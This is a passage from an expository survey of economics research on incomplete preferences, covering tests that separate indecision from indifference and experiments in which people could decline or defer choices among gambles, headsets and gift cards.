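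Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate this with three options, which correspond to the job-seeker's museum job (x), improved law-firm offer (y) and original law-firm offer (z). Given x and y, she picks each half the time, and she does the same with x and z, but she always picks y over z. Given all three, she picks x and y half the time each.

Suppose she varied her choices only among ties. Then x would be tied with both y and z, so by transitivity y and z would also be tied. But she always picks y over z, so no complete ranking of this kind fits her choices. An incomplete preference does fit if she prefers y to z and cannot rank x against either. From the full menu, she sometimes picks x and sometimes y, because she prefers no other option to either one, and she never picks z, because she prefers y. The same preference also explains her choices from all three pairs.

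The table lists this pattern alongside four others. Its last two columns show whether the frequencies fit a person whose choices vary only among tied options, or one whose choices vary only among unbeaten options.

| Pattern | x over y | x over z | y over z | x, y, z from all three | Ties only | Unbeaten only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tied favourites | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50%, 50%, 0% | Fits | Fits |
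| One near-certain favourite | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99%, 1%, 0% | Fits | Fits |
| Job-seeker | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50%, 50%, 0% | No | Fits |
| Job-seeker who sometimes slips | 50% | 50% | 99% | 50%, 49%, 1% | Fits | Fits |
| Two moods | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% | No | No |

The test for indifference ignores how often a person picks each option, which is a weakness. Someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 passes it, but Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that she prefers x and that her rare choices of y are mistakes or changes of mood.

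### Models that fit an incomplete preference

In several well-known models, the incomplete preference that fits the choice frequencies has a simple form that goes back to Luce. Each option has a utility U, and there is a threshold δ below which differences go unnoticed:

x ≻ y if and only if U(x) − U(y) > δ.

The threshold Luce model adds choice frequencies to this idea. A person first discards every option whose utility u is less than the highest u on the menu divided by 1 + α, for some positive number α. She then picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to u. Suppose three options have utilities of 2, 3 and 4, and α is 1/2, so an option survives if it has at least two thirds of the highest utility. Between 2 and 4, she always picks 4. Between 2 and 3, she picks 3 in 60 percent of choices. Between 3 and 4, she picks 4 in 57 percent of choices, and adding 2 to the menu doesn't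 change this because she discards it. The middle option is unranked against both of the others, just as the museum job is. Since the model compares ratios of utilities, the threshold applies to their logarithms, with U = log u and δ = log(1 + α).

The same frequencies also fit someone with a complete preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid call choices "compatible with experimentation" if they could come from a person who picks her best option most often and tries lower-ranked ones less often. Every threshold Luce model has this property. In the example, the complete ranking puts 4 above 3 and 3 above 2. An economist who assumes experimentation will conclude that the person is better off with 4 than with 3, while one who assumes indecision will leave the two unranked, and they can't tell from the frequencies alone who is right.

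Some recent work deliberately doesn't separate indecision from indifference. In one model in *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), people differ in how many places apart two options must be in an underlying order before they can distinguish them, and closer options count as "incomparable or indifferent". Grouping the two together is adequate for predicting choices, but not for deciding whether a small raise should settle the choice.

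Tversky's model of elimination by aspects also fits an incomplete preference. A person picks an attribute at random, with more important attributes more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until the remaining options all have the same attributes. She always chooses one option over another if it has all the other's attributes and at least one more. Suppose the original law-firm offer has only its location, with a weight of 50, and the improved offer adds a raise, with a weight of 1. The museum has only its interesting work, with a weight of 50. The job-seeker always takes the improved offer over the original. Against the museum, she takes the original half the time and the improved offer 50.5 percent of the time. Tversky's model therefore comes very close to the x, y, z pattern without ranking law firms against museums.

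Additive random utility models, the standard tool for analysing choices among a few options, raise a more serious problem. They give each option a fixed utility and add a random error whenever the person chooses. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that their version, in which the errors are bounded, always passes the test for lack of strict preference. Suppose three options have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and each error is 0.7 or −0.7 with equal probability. The worst option beats the middle one a quarter of the time, when their values are 1.7 and 1.3, and the middle one beats the best equally often. The worst never beats the best, because its highest value, 1.7, is below the best's lowest, 2.3. This person's choices show the same pattern of certainty and uncertainty as the job-seeker's, but this person has a complete ranking and makes errors.

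Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest viewing the threshold Luce, Tversky and additive random utility models as different ways to resolve incomparability, much like completion rules. But the additive random utility model can equally describe someone who has definite preferences and makes mistakes.

### What frequencies leave open

The indifference and indecision tests depend only on whether each choice probability is zero, so Ok and Tserenjigmid treat them as necessary but not sufficient conditions. If a person sometimes picks each option in every menu, her choices pass the indifference test trivially, because a ranking with everything tied fits them. The Boltzmann model always produces such choices, since it gives every option some chance. The job-seeker's choices also fit this pattern if she slips once in a hundred choices between y and z, and once in a hundred from the full menu. Davidson and Marschak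 warned in 1959 that treating every inconsistency as indifference would "probably make indifference all-pervasive", as quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024).

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because nobody can observe that a probability is exactly zero. If the job-seeker picks y over z in 20 trials out of 20, her chance of picking z could still be 14 percent, since an option with that chance goes unpicked in about 5 percent of 20-trial runs.

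Using more of the information in the frequencies helps somewhat. The choices of the job-seeker who slips are not compatible with experimentation. Her even splits would make x equal to both y and z, but she picks y more often than z from every menu that contains both, so y would have to rank above z. This conclusion holds despite her slips, but only if the splits are exactly even. If she picked x 51 percent of the time against each of the others, her choices would be compatible with a ranking of x above y above z. An observer would need about 10,000 choices for that one-point difference from an even split to equal two standard errors. The Boltzmann model would still fit badly, because it restricts the size of the percentages as well as their order.

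Fluctuating tastes can produce exactly the same choice frequencies as the original pattern. Suppose the job-seeker ranks x above y above z on half of all days, and y above z above x on the other half. She then splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, always picks y over z, and from all three picks x half the time and y half the time. Yet she has a complete preference every day. A crowd in which half the people hold each ranking permanently would produce the same frequencies, so pooled data from different people cannot show that anyone is indecisive.

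The indecision test excludes some fluctuating tastes. For example, a person might rank y above x above z on some days and z above x above y on others. She sometimes picks x over y and sometimes picks x over z, but she never picks x from all three because y or z always ranks higher. Ok and Tserenjigmid's general condition is that if none of her rankings puts an option first on a menu, some single option on that menu must beat it under all of them. This pattern fails the condition because neither y nor z beats x under both rankings.

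But a person with an incomplete preference could also fail the test. Suppose she applies the unanimity rule to both rankings and, when they disagree, follows one of them at random. All three options are then incomparable for her, but she never picks x from the full menu. She fails because the test assumes that she gives every unbeaten option some chance. The test also misses indecision when the completion rule is not random, such as comparing worst cases.

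The problem is harder still when the observer cannot choose the menus. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show that testing whether choices maximize an incomplete preference is then computationally hard and may even require an infinite dataset.

### Evidence from many different budgets

Another approach is to give each person many different menus instead of the same one repeatedly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, had each subject divide a budget among three securities 50 times. Each security paid off in one of three equally likely states, and its price varied between choices.

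Rose (1958) showed that with only two goods, any cycle in a person's choices must contain a direct reversal, in which she picks one bundle when she can afford another and later does the opposite. Two-good experiments therefore cannot separate incompleteness from intransitivity. The third security allows choices to form a cycle without any direct reversal, which would point to a complete but intransitive preference.

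Dembo and colleagues found that 83.9 percent of subjects were not perfectly consistent, and that the choices of all these subjects included direct reversals, not just cycles. This counts against giving up transitivity to keep completeness, since complete but cyclic preferences cannot produce direct reversals. But errors and fluctuating tastes can produce them just as easily as indecision. Dembo and colleagues treat the inconsistencies as errors and measure the share of the budget they waste, which was less than 5 percent for 63.1 percent of subjects.

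*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices with those from a similar experiment in which 154 subjects did not know the probabilities of two of the three states. If imprecise beliefs caused the reversals, subjects should have been less consistent when the probabilities were unknown, but they were about equally consistent. Of the 154 subjects, 13.0 percent were perfectly consistent, compared with 16.1 percent when the probabilities were known, and the distributions of consistency scores were very similar. Imprecise beliefs therefore do not seem to be the main source of inconsistency in this task, although a habit of comparing worst cases could have hidden their effect. For 42.9 percent of subjects, a model that puts fixed weights on the worst and best cases explained choices better than one that treats the three states as equally likely.

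### Asking for more than one pick

Quite different preferences can produce the same choices, so an observer needs more information and could, for example, let people choose several options. Bouacida (2021) had subjects choose among four paid tasks, paid them a small amount for each additional task they chose, and then drew one of their choices at random. This recovered the full set of best options for 18 percent of subjects. The payment causes some of the difficulty, since it gives people a reason to include an option they like slightly less.

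Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, removed that payment. His subjects could pick any number of gift-card pairs from each menu, knowing that one menu would later determine their reward. Those who had picked every option on that menu received one at random. The others made a final choice from it and lost some of their cash if they switched to something they had not picked. Someone who strictly prefers one option therefore has a reason not to pick everything, while someone who is indifferent loses nothing by doing so. But a person who cannot rank two options may also pick both, so the observer still needs the small-improvement test to distinguish indecision from indifference.

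Answers to other questions can also separate the explanations. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for more time, while someone who cannot rank the options may hope to learn which she prefers. A person with a convex preference may pay for a coin toss that a merely indifferent person would not value. Someone who misread the contract on Monday should want to correct her answer when she sees it next to Thursday's, but the job-seeker can compare her two answers and find nothing to correct.

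## Are people more consistent when they may decline to choose?

If people contradict themselves because they have to choose between options they cannot rank, they should contradict themselves less often when they may decline. Researchers have tested this with gambles, headsets and gift cards, offering the same options with and without the chance to decline. People who could decline were usually more consistent. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from incomplete preferences, because people who skip the hard questions make fewer and easier choices.

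### How the experiments let people decline

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, each of 639 online subjects compared 25 gambles with gamble p from the earlier example and 25 with gamble r. In one block of questions, a subject could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank them exactly the same, or say she didn't know how she ranked them. The other block had the same 50 comparisons but allowed only the first two answers. The order of the blocks varied across subjects.

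Experimenters usually pay subjects by giving them an option they picked, but a subject who answers "I don't know" has picked nothing. If the experimenters tossed a coin for her, people who like leaving things to chance would also give that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told subjects that an algorithm would use their answers to learn which gambles they liked. The algorithm left out every comparison a subject said she could not make, estimated her preferences from the rest, and used them to award her a gamble that was not in the questions she had answered. She therefore had a reason to rank the gambles she could compare, but none to invent rankings for the others.

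Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged subjects for deferring a choice in two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews. Subjects saw five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare. The only wireless one, for example, came from a little-known brand. Each subject saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to pick a headset every time, while others could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, who made a final choice from it, and one subject in four won the headset she chose. Winners also received £7 in the first experiment and £8 in the second, minus any fees. Deferring cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while picking a headset and later switching to another cost £4 in the first and £6 in the second.

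In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) used a similar scheme in the gift-card experiment described above, where people could pick several options from a menu. The 273 subjects in his analysis each saw 50 menus of two to four options, each a pair of £10 gift cards. Of these subjects, 138 had to pick at least one option and 135 could defer. Deferring cost 30p of a £2.40 cash payment, and switching cost £1.20.

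The expected cost of one deferral was less than a penny in all three laboratory experiments, because a subject paid the fee only if the draw landed on that menu, and in the headset experiments only if she also won. Deferring also let her avoid the larger fee for switching. In the second headset experiment the switching fee was twelve times the deferral fee, so deferring could make sense for anyone who put her chance of switching above one in twelve. Someone with a complete but changeable preference might defer for this reason, so a deferral does not prove that she cannot rank the options.

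### How often people declined

In the gamble experiment, 39 percent of subjects said at least once that they did not know how they ranked two gambles, but this answer was given in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. Subjects who gave it did so 3.3 times out of 50 on average, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. In the headset experiment, about 35 percent of the subjects who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half the menus. With gift cards, 51 percent deferred at least once, and they did so on about 7 of 50 menus.

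In other studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, between 10 and 87 percent of subjects expressed indecision. The lowest figure comes from experiments in the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for subjects who said "I do not know." The highest comes from a 2015 experiment in which subjects could say they were unsure without affecting their pay, which depended on a best estimate they also had to give. These percentages depend on the task and the consequences of declining, so they do not measure how common incomplete preferences are in general.

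Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects did not use "I don't know" interchangeably with reporting a tie. When a gamble came up against itself, 93 percent reported a tie and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were very different. "I don't know" was also the slowest answer, at 10.5 seconds on average compared with 8.8 for a strict ranking, though this difference could be chance. Still, subjects reported ties in 4.5 percent of comparisons between different gambles, more often than they said they didn't know. Exact ties should be rare under the unanimity rule, so some of these subjects may have resembled Mandler's couple choosing a film.

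Another worry is that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment rule is not strictly incentive compatible, meaning that a truthful answer is not guaranteed to serve the subject best. Subjects knew little about the algorithm, and someone with odd beliefs about it might have tried to manipulate it. In one of the two algorithms, a subject's answers also changed which gambles she could win. Nielsen and Rigotti found no sign that this mattered. Answers from the 501 subjects who faced one algorithm and the 138 who faced the other were statistically indistinguishable. The strict rankings matched 86 percent of the choices the same people made in the forced block, where the usual payment rule applied.

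These checks mainly support the reports of rankings and ties. Reports of incompleteness are harder to check, because an experimenter rarely knows when a subject ought to give one. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore gave another 200 people some gambles with payoffs hidden behind symbols. When the hidden sum was the same in both gambles, and so did not matter, 94 percent ranked a gamble paying $14 or the hidden sum above one paying $8 or the hidden sum. When two gambles both paid $14 or a hidden sum, but the hidden sums differed, 36 percent said they did not know which they preferred. About half said so when the payoffs were deliberately confusing formulas. In this treatment, 76 percent said at least once that they did not know.

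So people are willing to admit that they cannot compare two gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that their main figure of 39 percent is a lower bound, since many choices outside the laboratory are more complex. But a subject who cannot work out what a gamble pays lacks information about it, and might rank it easily once someone did the arithmetic. This treatment therefore provides little evidence about people who understand their options and still cannot rank them.

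Imprecise beliefs do not seem to explain most of the incompleteness. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported incompleteness, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. Nielsen and Rigotti also told two new groups of about 150 people the exact probability, which was one third for one group and one half for the other. Of these subjects, 37 percent reported incompleteness, almost the same as before. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes are the main source. Their conclusion fits Dembo and colleagues' finding that unknown probabilities did not make people less consistent. However, subjects might also have struggled with the calculation, which is no easier when the probability is known.

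### The gap in consistency

Costa-Gomes and colleagues measured consistency in several ways. They counted direct reversals, which violate WARP, and violations of the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which also rules out longer cycles. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices that must be dropped for the rest to fit a complete ranking. The Swaps index also counts how many better options the person passed over in those choices. If a subject's choices from pairs rank z above x above y, but she picks y from all three, the Houtman–Maks index is 1 and the Swaps index is 2, because she passed over both z and x.

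Gerasimou extended the Houtman–Maks index to allow for partial mistakes. For example, a subject who has two equally good favourites and picks only one makes half a mistake.

| Measure | Forced to choose | Free to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles: choices violating transitivity | 4.0% | 1.7%, or 3.3% counting ties |
| Headsets: subjects with no reversals | 57% | 71% |
| Headsets: average WARP violations | 3.63 | 2.65 |
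| Headsets: average SARP violations | 15.02 | 12.19 |
| Headsets: average Houtman–Maks index | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Headsets: average Swaps index | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Gift cards: subjects with no mistakes | 4% | 13% |
| Gift cards: median mistakes in 50 menus | 4.96 | 3.50 |

People who could decline were more consistent in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The headset figures combine both experiments, and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in either experiment alone. With gift cards, 59 percent of subjects in the free group and 51 percent in the forced group made at most five mistakes, which is not a significant difference. In a third experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues had subjects choose between pairs of gambles and found no significant overall difference between the groups.

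The most serious objection is that declining raises these scores mechanically, because a person cannot contradict herself on a menu she skips. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated random choosers for each real subject, using only the menus on which that subject had made a choice. They then subtracted the share of random choosers who passed the consistency test from the share of real subjects who did. Random choosers almost never passed in the forced group, so its score stayed at 57 percent. In the free group about 10 percent passed, mostly those matched to subjects who had made few choices, and the score fell from 71 to 61 percent. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 14 percentage points to 4.

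The correction probably goes too far for someone who defers often but would have been consistent on every menu. She loses credit because random choosers could be equally consistent over the few choices she made. The correction hardly matters in the gift-card experiment, where people skipped a smaller share of the menus. The share of perfectly consistent subjects there is still 4 percent in the forced group and 13 percent in the free group.

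The gift-card results also suggest that people skip the menus on which they would have made the most mistakes. The 69 people who deferred at least once averaged 3.58 mistakes. The 66 who could have deferred but never did averaged 5.31, almost the same as the forced group's 5.38. If the forced group contained the same share of people inclined to defer, and the option makes no difference to those who never use it, then people inclined to defer made about 5.4 mistakes when forced to choose, 1.9 more than when they could defer. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the menus, skipping 7 out of 50 would have prevented only about 0.8. However, Gerasimou ran the free sessions in September 2019 and the forced ones in January 2020 and September 2021, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

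Either incomplete preferences or ordinary error would explain why people skip these menus. If people who follow the Boltzmann model have a complete ranking but defer when options are close in utility, they will still look more consistent, because the choices they do make will be the easy ones.

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, each person answered the same questions in both blocks. Among the transitivity violations in the forced block, 29 percent involved a comparison that the subject had called a tie or impossible to rank in the free block. Nielsen and Rigotti take this to mean that indifference and incompleteness explain a significant share of the violations. However, 22 percent of the consistent choices also involved such a comparison. These figures imply that forced choices violated transitivity about 5.2 percent of the time when they involved such a comparison and about 3.7 percent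 when they did not. Dropping these comparisons would therefore lower the overall rate only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent, while the rate for strict rankings in the free block was 1.7 percent.

Most of that difference must have another cause. Subjects may have taken more care when they had four possible answers. They spent 8.8 seconds on a strict ranking in the free block and 7.6 seconds on the same comparisons in the forced block, although some of the extra time must have gone to reading the longer list. Doubts may also come and go, so that a subject who hesitated in the forced block could rank the same gambles without difficulty in the free block.

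Gerasimou's forced subjects also seem to have relied on shortcuts more than the free group did. They tended to pick options nearer the top of the list, and they more often picked everything on the menu. Taking the first acceptable option is a kind of completion rule, and it can produce contradictions because the order of the list is unrelated to a person's preferences.

### Indecisive people

If indecisiveness causes the inconsistency, then the option to decline should mainly help indecisive people. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this with a 22-statement personality questionnaire at the end of each session, which included statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision" and "I find it easy to make decisions". They compared the third of subjects who scored highest on indecisiveness with the third who scored lowest. The table shows the share of each group who made no reversals.

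| Questionnaire score | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70% | 72% |
| Indecisive | 47% | 78% |

Indecisive people were much more consistent when they could decline to choose, but the option made almost no difference to decisive people. The Houtman–Maks index shows the same pattern. Among indecisive subjects, it averaged 1.10 for those forced to choose and 0.53 for those who could decline. Among decisive subjects, the averages were 0.43 and 0.52. Error alone does not obviously explain why the difference appears only among people who call themselves indecisive.

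Two reasons for caution remain. Subjects in the free group who deferred at least once had higher indecisiveness scores than those who never deferred, so the indecisive subjects probably made fewer choices. These figures do not correct for that. Subjects also answered the questionnaire after the experiment, so some may have described themselves as indecisive because they had just spent half an hour struggling to choose between headsets.

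Some people defer even when they have nothing to compare. The first headset experiment included five menus with only one headset, and 58 subjects who could defer did so on at least one of these menus, even though deferring could only cost them money. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these subjects, leaving 86 in the free group, and report that the main results hold with or without them. These deferrals suggest that many people had a reason to defer other than difficulty comparing headsets, such as a misunderstanding of the task or a general wish to wait.

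Subjects in that experiment could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to learn more. Subjects in the second experiment learned nothing new before their final choice, yet they deferred about as often. The desire for more information is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they deferred, although the fee was also lower in the second experiment.

### Hidden indecision or error?

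Nielsen and Rigotti also found that when subjects had ranked one gamble strictly above another in the free block, they chose the other gamble in the forced block 14 percent of the time. 95 percent of subjects did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these subjects had incomplete preferences without realising it. Including those who said "I don't know", they put the share of people with incomplete preferences at 98 percent.

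That figure counts every subject who reversed at least once. The typical subject strictly ranked about 45 pairs of different gambles, which gave her about 45 opportunities to contradict herself. Someone who reversed one comparison in 15, for whatever reason, would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one reversal. The figure would therefore be almost as high if everyone had complete preferences and was occasionally careless.

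The average reversal rate of 14 percent is more informative, but careless errors could also explain it. If people made a mistake on one answer in 13 in each block, their two answers would disagree about 14 percent of the time. The experiment also provides direct evidence of carelessness. When one gamble paid more than the other whether or not the word was a verb, subjects failed to rank it higher in 11 percent of comparisons. A lack of preference probably doesn't explain these answers, since people presumably prefer more money to less.

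Nielsen and Rigotti's best evidence for hidden incompleteness is that reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often said they could not answer. Across questions, the share of subjects who reversed their ranking correlated with the share who reported incompleteness at 0.83 for comparisons with p and 0.80 for comparisons with r. Slips that were equally likely on every question would not produce this pattern, but slips that are more likely when two gambles are close in value would, provided that people also tend to say "I don't know" about those gambles. The correlation shows that some comparisons are harder than others for most people, but not whether someone who reversed a ranking had a preference and lost track of it or had no preference to begin with. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish incompleteness from stochastic choice.

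Inattention could also cause reversals. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) reanalysed two experiments in which subjects chose from menus of up to four or five options. Most subjects' choices fitted a complete ranking perfectly. They tested two kinds of model on the other subjects' choices: models in which a person has a complete ranking but overlooks some options, and models in which a person shortlists options by one criterion and then chooses among them by another. Together, these models accounted for nearly all of those choices.

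Suppose a person picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when she sees all three. A simple explanation is that she ranks x above y above z, but overlooks x when z is the only other option. The model allows this, though it seems odd that she would notice x on the longer menu and miss it on the shorter one. Akgün and Gerasimou count 11 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention that fit these four choices under one version of the model, and the rankings are not all the same. A cycle therefore does not prove that a preference is incomplete. The attention models would also fit many sets of random choices, so a good fit is not proof of inattention either.

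### Complete and incomplete preferences compared

Gerasimou let subjects pick several options or none, so he could compare whole patterns of choice instead of counting contradictions. He tested utility maximization, which assumes a complete ranking, against two models of incomplete preference. In the first, undominated choice, a person picks every option that Sen's maximization permits. In the second, dominant choice, she defers unless one option is at least as good as all the others, which is Gerasimou's earlier rule.

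For each subject and model, he searched for the preference that came closest to reproducing all 50 decisions. He counted a subject as well explained if the best model left at most five mistakes. This standard is demanding, since all of the 10,000 random choosers he simulated for each treatment made at least 13.

Gerasimou (2026), in the latest version of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, reports that about 55 percent of subjects fit at least one of three models well. Utility maximization does best for 33 percent and one of the incomplete-preference models for 22 percent. The remaining 45 percent fit none of the three closely, so even in this experiment much of the inconsistency is not the kind that a stable incomplete preference would produce.

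In Gerasimou's December 2024 version, a complete preference best fit the choices of 61 of the 138 people in the forced group, and an incomplete one best fit those of 16. In the free group, a complete preference best fit the choices of 30 of 135 people, and an incomplete one those of 44, including 37 who followed dominant choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, many people who appear to have a complete preference when forced to choose would show an incomplete one when allowed to defer.

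Part of this difference comes from the method. Every deferral counts as a mistake under utility maximization, so the model cannot fit anyone who defers more than five times. Dominant choice could not be the best-fitting model in the forced group because nobody there could defer. To check whether the 37 people might have fitted dominant choice by luck, Gerasimou simulated subjects who deferred on the same menus and otherwise picked at random. All 37 fitted the model better than at least 97.5 percent of their simulated counterparts. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that dominant choice explained the headset decisions, including deferrals, better than utility maximization did. Most people who deferred departed from utility maximization mainly by deferring, not by making contradictory choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call such behaviour "not-yet-rational", because a person whose choices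 never conflict could still complete her ranking later.

Dominant choice also explains why people deferred less often on longer menus, which might be expected to be harder. They deferred on 12 percent of menus with two gift-card options, 7 percent of those with three and 4 percent of those with four. Suppose someone likes one of the six options best and cannot rank the other five. She defers only when her favourite is missing, which happens on two thirds of the two-option menus, half of the three-option menus and one third of the four-option menus. People also do not seem to have deferred to finish quickly, since they took an average of 6 seconds to defer when there were two options and 13 seconds when there were four.

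Indecision is easier to tell from indifference when people may pick more than one option. Under dominant choice, someone offered only two gift-card pairs picks both if indifferent between them and defers if unable to rank them. Under undominated choice, the person picks both in either case, so the observer still needs Eliaz and Ok's test. Of the 37 people who followed dominant choice, 30 were indifferent between some options and unable to rank others. Of the 23 who followed undominated choice, 16 had preferences for which that test can distinguish indifference from indecision.

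The models describe groups better than individuals. Gerasimou split each person's decisions into the first 25 and the last 25 and tested the models again on each half. In the free group, 74 people were explained well by some model, but the same model fit best in both halves and overall for only 15 of them. Another 17 moved from an incomplete preference to a complete one, perhaps because they had worked out what they wanted, and 8 moved the other way.

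## Do people pay to postpone a hard choice or hand it over?

Deferring in the headset and gift-card experiments cost less than a penny on average, so subjects needed only a slight reason to do it. Someone who gives up a definite sum to avoid choosing needs a stronger reason, and being unable to rank the options could be one. Researchers have let people pay to choose later or to leave a choice to chance, and have studied when people ask someone else to decide.

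### Adding a second good option

Adding a second good product to a shop never makes a utility-maximizing shopper leave without buying, since the best product available is at least as good as before. But Tversky and Shafir (1992) reported in *Choice under Conflict* that adding or improving options can make people more likely to put off a decision, look for alternatives or take the default. In one of their problems, people could rent an apartment or wait to learn about others. More people wanted to wait when they saw two apartments, with different rents and distances from campus, than when they saw one.

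In the first study in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997), 190 marketing students imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They saw one or two models of each on special sale and could buy one, ask for more information or look for other brands. Some students saw a second model that was about as attractive as the first but differed from it in two or four features, while others saw one that was clearly inferior.

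A shopper who sees two good models on sale might conclude that sales are common and keep looking. So in his second study, Dhar showed all 300 students the same five models before telling them which one or two the first store had in stock. He also varied how much the models in the attractive pairs differed. The table shows the share who bought nothing, averaged over the four products in each study.

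| Models in the store | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive model | 41% | 36% |
| Two attractive models, fewer or smaller trade-offs | 53% | 47% |
| Two attractive models, more or larger trade-offs | 51% | 48% |
| One attractive and one inferior model | 28% | 18% |

Adding a second attractive model raised the share of people who bought nothing by 11 or 12 percentage points. In the second study, students in every group were similarly optimistic about finding another sale, so differences in optimism do not explain the rise.

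Dhar also had 30 students think aloud while they chose. When two models were equally attractive, those who bought one made an average of 2.6 favourable comments about it and 1.4 about the other, while those who deferred made 2.6 about one and 2.4 about the other.

The number and size of the trade-offs made little difference. Dhar took this as evidence that people postpone choosing because no option is clearly more attractive, rather than because trade-offs are painful. The unanimity rule also predicts that size should not matter, at least if each candidate ranking gives every feature a fixed weight. Doubling all the differences between two cameras doubles the gap between them in every ranking without changing which one ranks higher, so rankings that disagreed still disagree.

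Other parts of the results fit incomplete preferences less well. Under Gerasimou's dominant-choice rule, a person always takes the only available option, yet two in five students in the first study turned down the only model offered. The rule also cannot explain why adding an inferior model made students more likely to buy. Incomparability explains at most the extra deferral when students saw two attractive models.

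In one of Dhar's later studies, the difference in attractiveness had a significantly smaller effect after students practised trading the options off against money. Perhaps they did not know how much each feature was worth to them until they practised. In that case their preferences were incomplete at first, but a little thought was enough to partly complete them.

However, *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* casts doubt on whether the original findings can be reproduced. It reports 40 replications of the effects found by Tversky and Shafir, Dhar, and Luce, with 26,703 participants in total, and calls for more research to establish any robust link between conflict and deferral. The shopping studies are therefore weak evidence that people avoid choosing because they cannot rank the options. They also compare different groups of people making imaginary purchases,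 so they cannot show which individuals were indecisive.

### Paying to wait

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested whether people would give up real money to postpone a choice. Each subject came to two sessions. In the first, she compared sure gains with lotteries that had two equally likely gains, and could either commit to one or wait and choose in the second session. Committing at once earned a small bonus, because an indifferent subject might otherwise wait for no particular reason. An indifferent subject would take the bonus, so one who still waited must have strictly preferred to wait.

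Suppose a lottery pays €20 or €6 with equal probability, and the bonus is 50 cents. A subject might commit to the lottery when the sure gain is below €9, commit to the sure gain when it is above €11, and wait in between. The width of this range, here €2, measures her indecisiveness. The design also includes the small-improvement test, because raising the sure gain from €9.50 to €10.50 does not settle her choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that indecisiveness was significantly greater than zero and about the same for more and less risky lotteries. Their subjects were still risk-averse overall when the analysis allowed for incomplete preferences.

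This interpretation depends on what Danan calls the "reflecting-then-acting" assumption, that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing now to either one. This assumption can fail in both directions.

A person might pay to wait even though she can rank the options today. Suppose she expects the same lottery to be worth €8 or €12 to her by the second session, with equal probability, depending on how much she needs cash that week. Today she values it at the average, €10, and can rank it against any sure gain. If the sure gain is €10, waiting lets her take the lottery when it is worth €12 and the sure gain otherwise. That is worth €11 on average, so she would give up as much as €1 to wait. With a bonus of 50 cents, she waits whenever the sure gain is between €9 and €11, just as the indecisive subject does. A bonus of €1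 would stop her from waiting at all, so the width of the range depends partly on the bonus.

Conversely, someone who cannot rank the options may see no point in giving up the bonus to wait if her values conflict and she expects to be just as torn next week. The experiment is therefore better at detecting what Sen calls tentative incompleteness than the assertive kind. The lottery's odds were already known, so a subject who waited could learn nothing new about the lottery itself, though she could hope to learn how she felt about the risk.

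*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) studies a person who follows the rule of always keeping her options open when in doubt. She chooses between menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. She has a preference for flexibility if she never considers a menu worse after options are added. The paper proves that, under standard independence and continuity assumptions, a person who follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must have a preference for flexibility over all menus.

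A dieter may prefer a restaurant without desserts because she does not want to be tempted. The theorem rules out this preference if there is even one pair of menus she cannot rank and she always keeps her options open when in doubt. Since it seems possible to be both indecisive and tempted by dessert, people probably either do not always keep their options open when in doubt or violate one of the theorem's other assumptions.

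A person may also dislike a menu because she expects the choice to be difficult. The job-seeker might welcome both offers if she expects to know which she prefers by the deadline, but wish she had only one if she expects to still be undecided. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022) designed an experiment around this distinction in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*. They hypothesized that the same person could value flexibility in one situation and dislike having a choice in another, depending on whether the options were incomparable and when that would be resolved. If they are right, someone who refuses to pay for a larger menu may still be unable to rank the options on it.

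### How much is it worth not to decide?

Most economic theories attribute deferral to something outside the immediate choice, such as information that will arrive later, a change of taste or a tendency to procrastinate. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, calls these sources extrinsic and contrasts them with an intrinsic one, not being sure what to choose. He suggests this may explain why investors pay fund managers whose information does not seem to justify the fee. It might also explain why people consult horoscopes when a decision is difficult, even if they do not expect to learn much.

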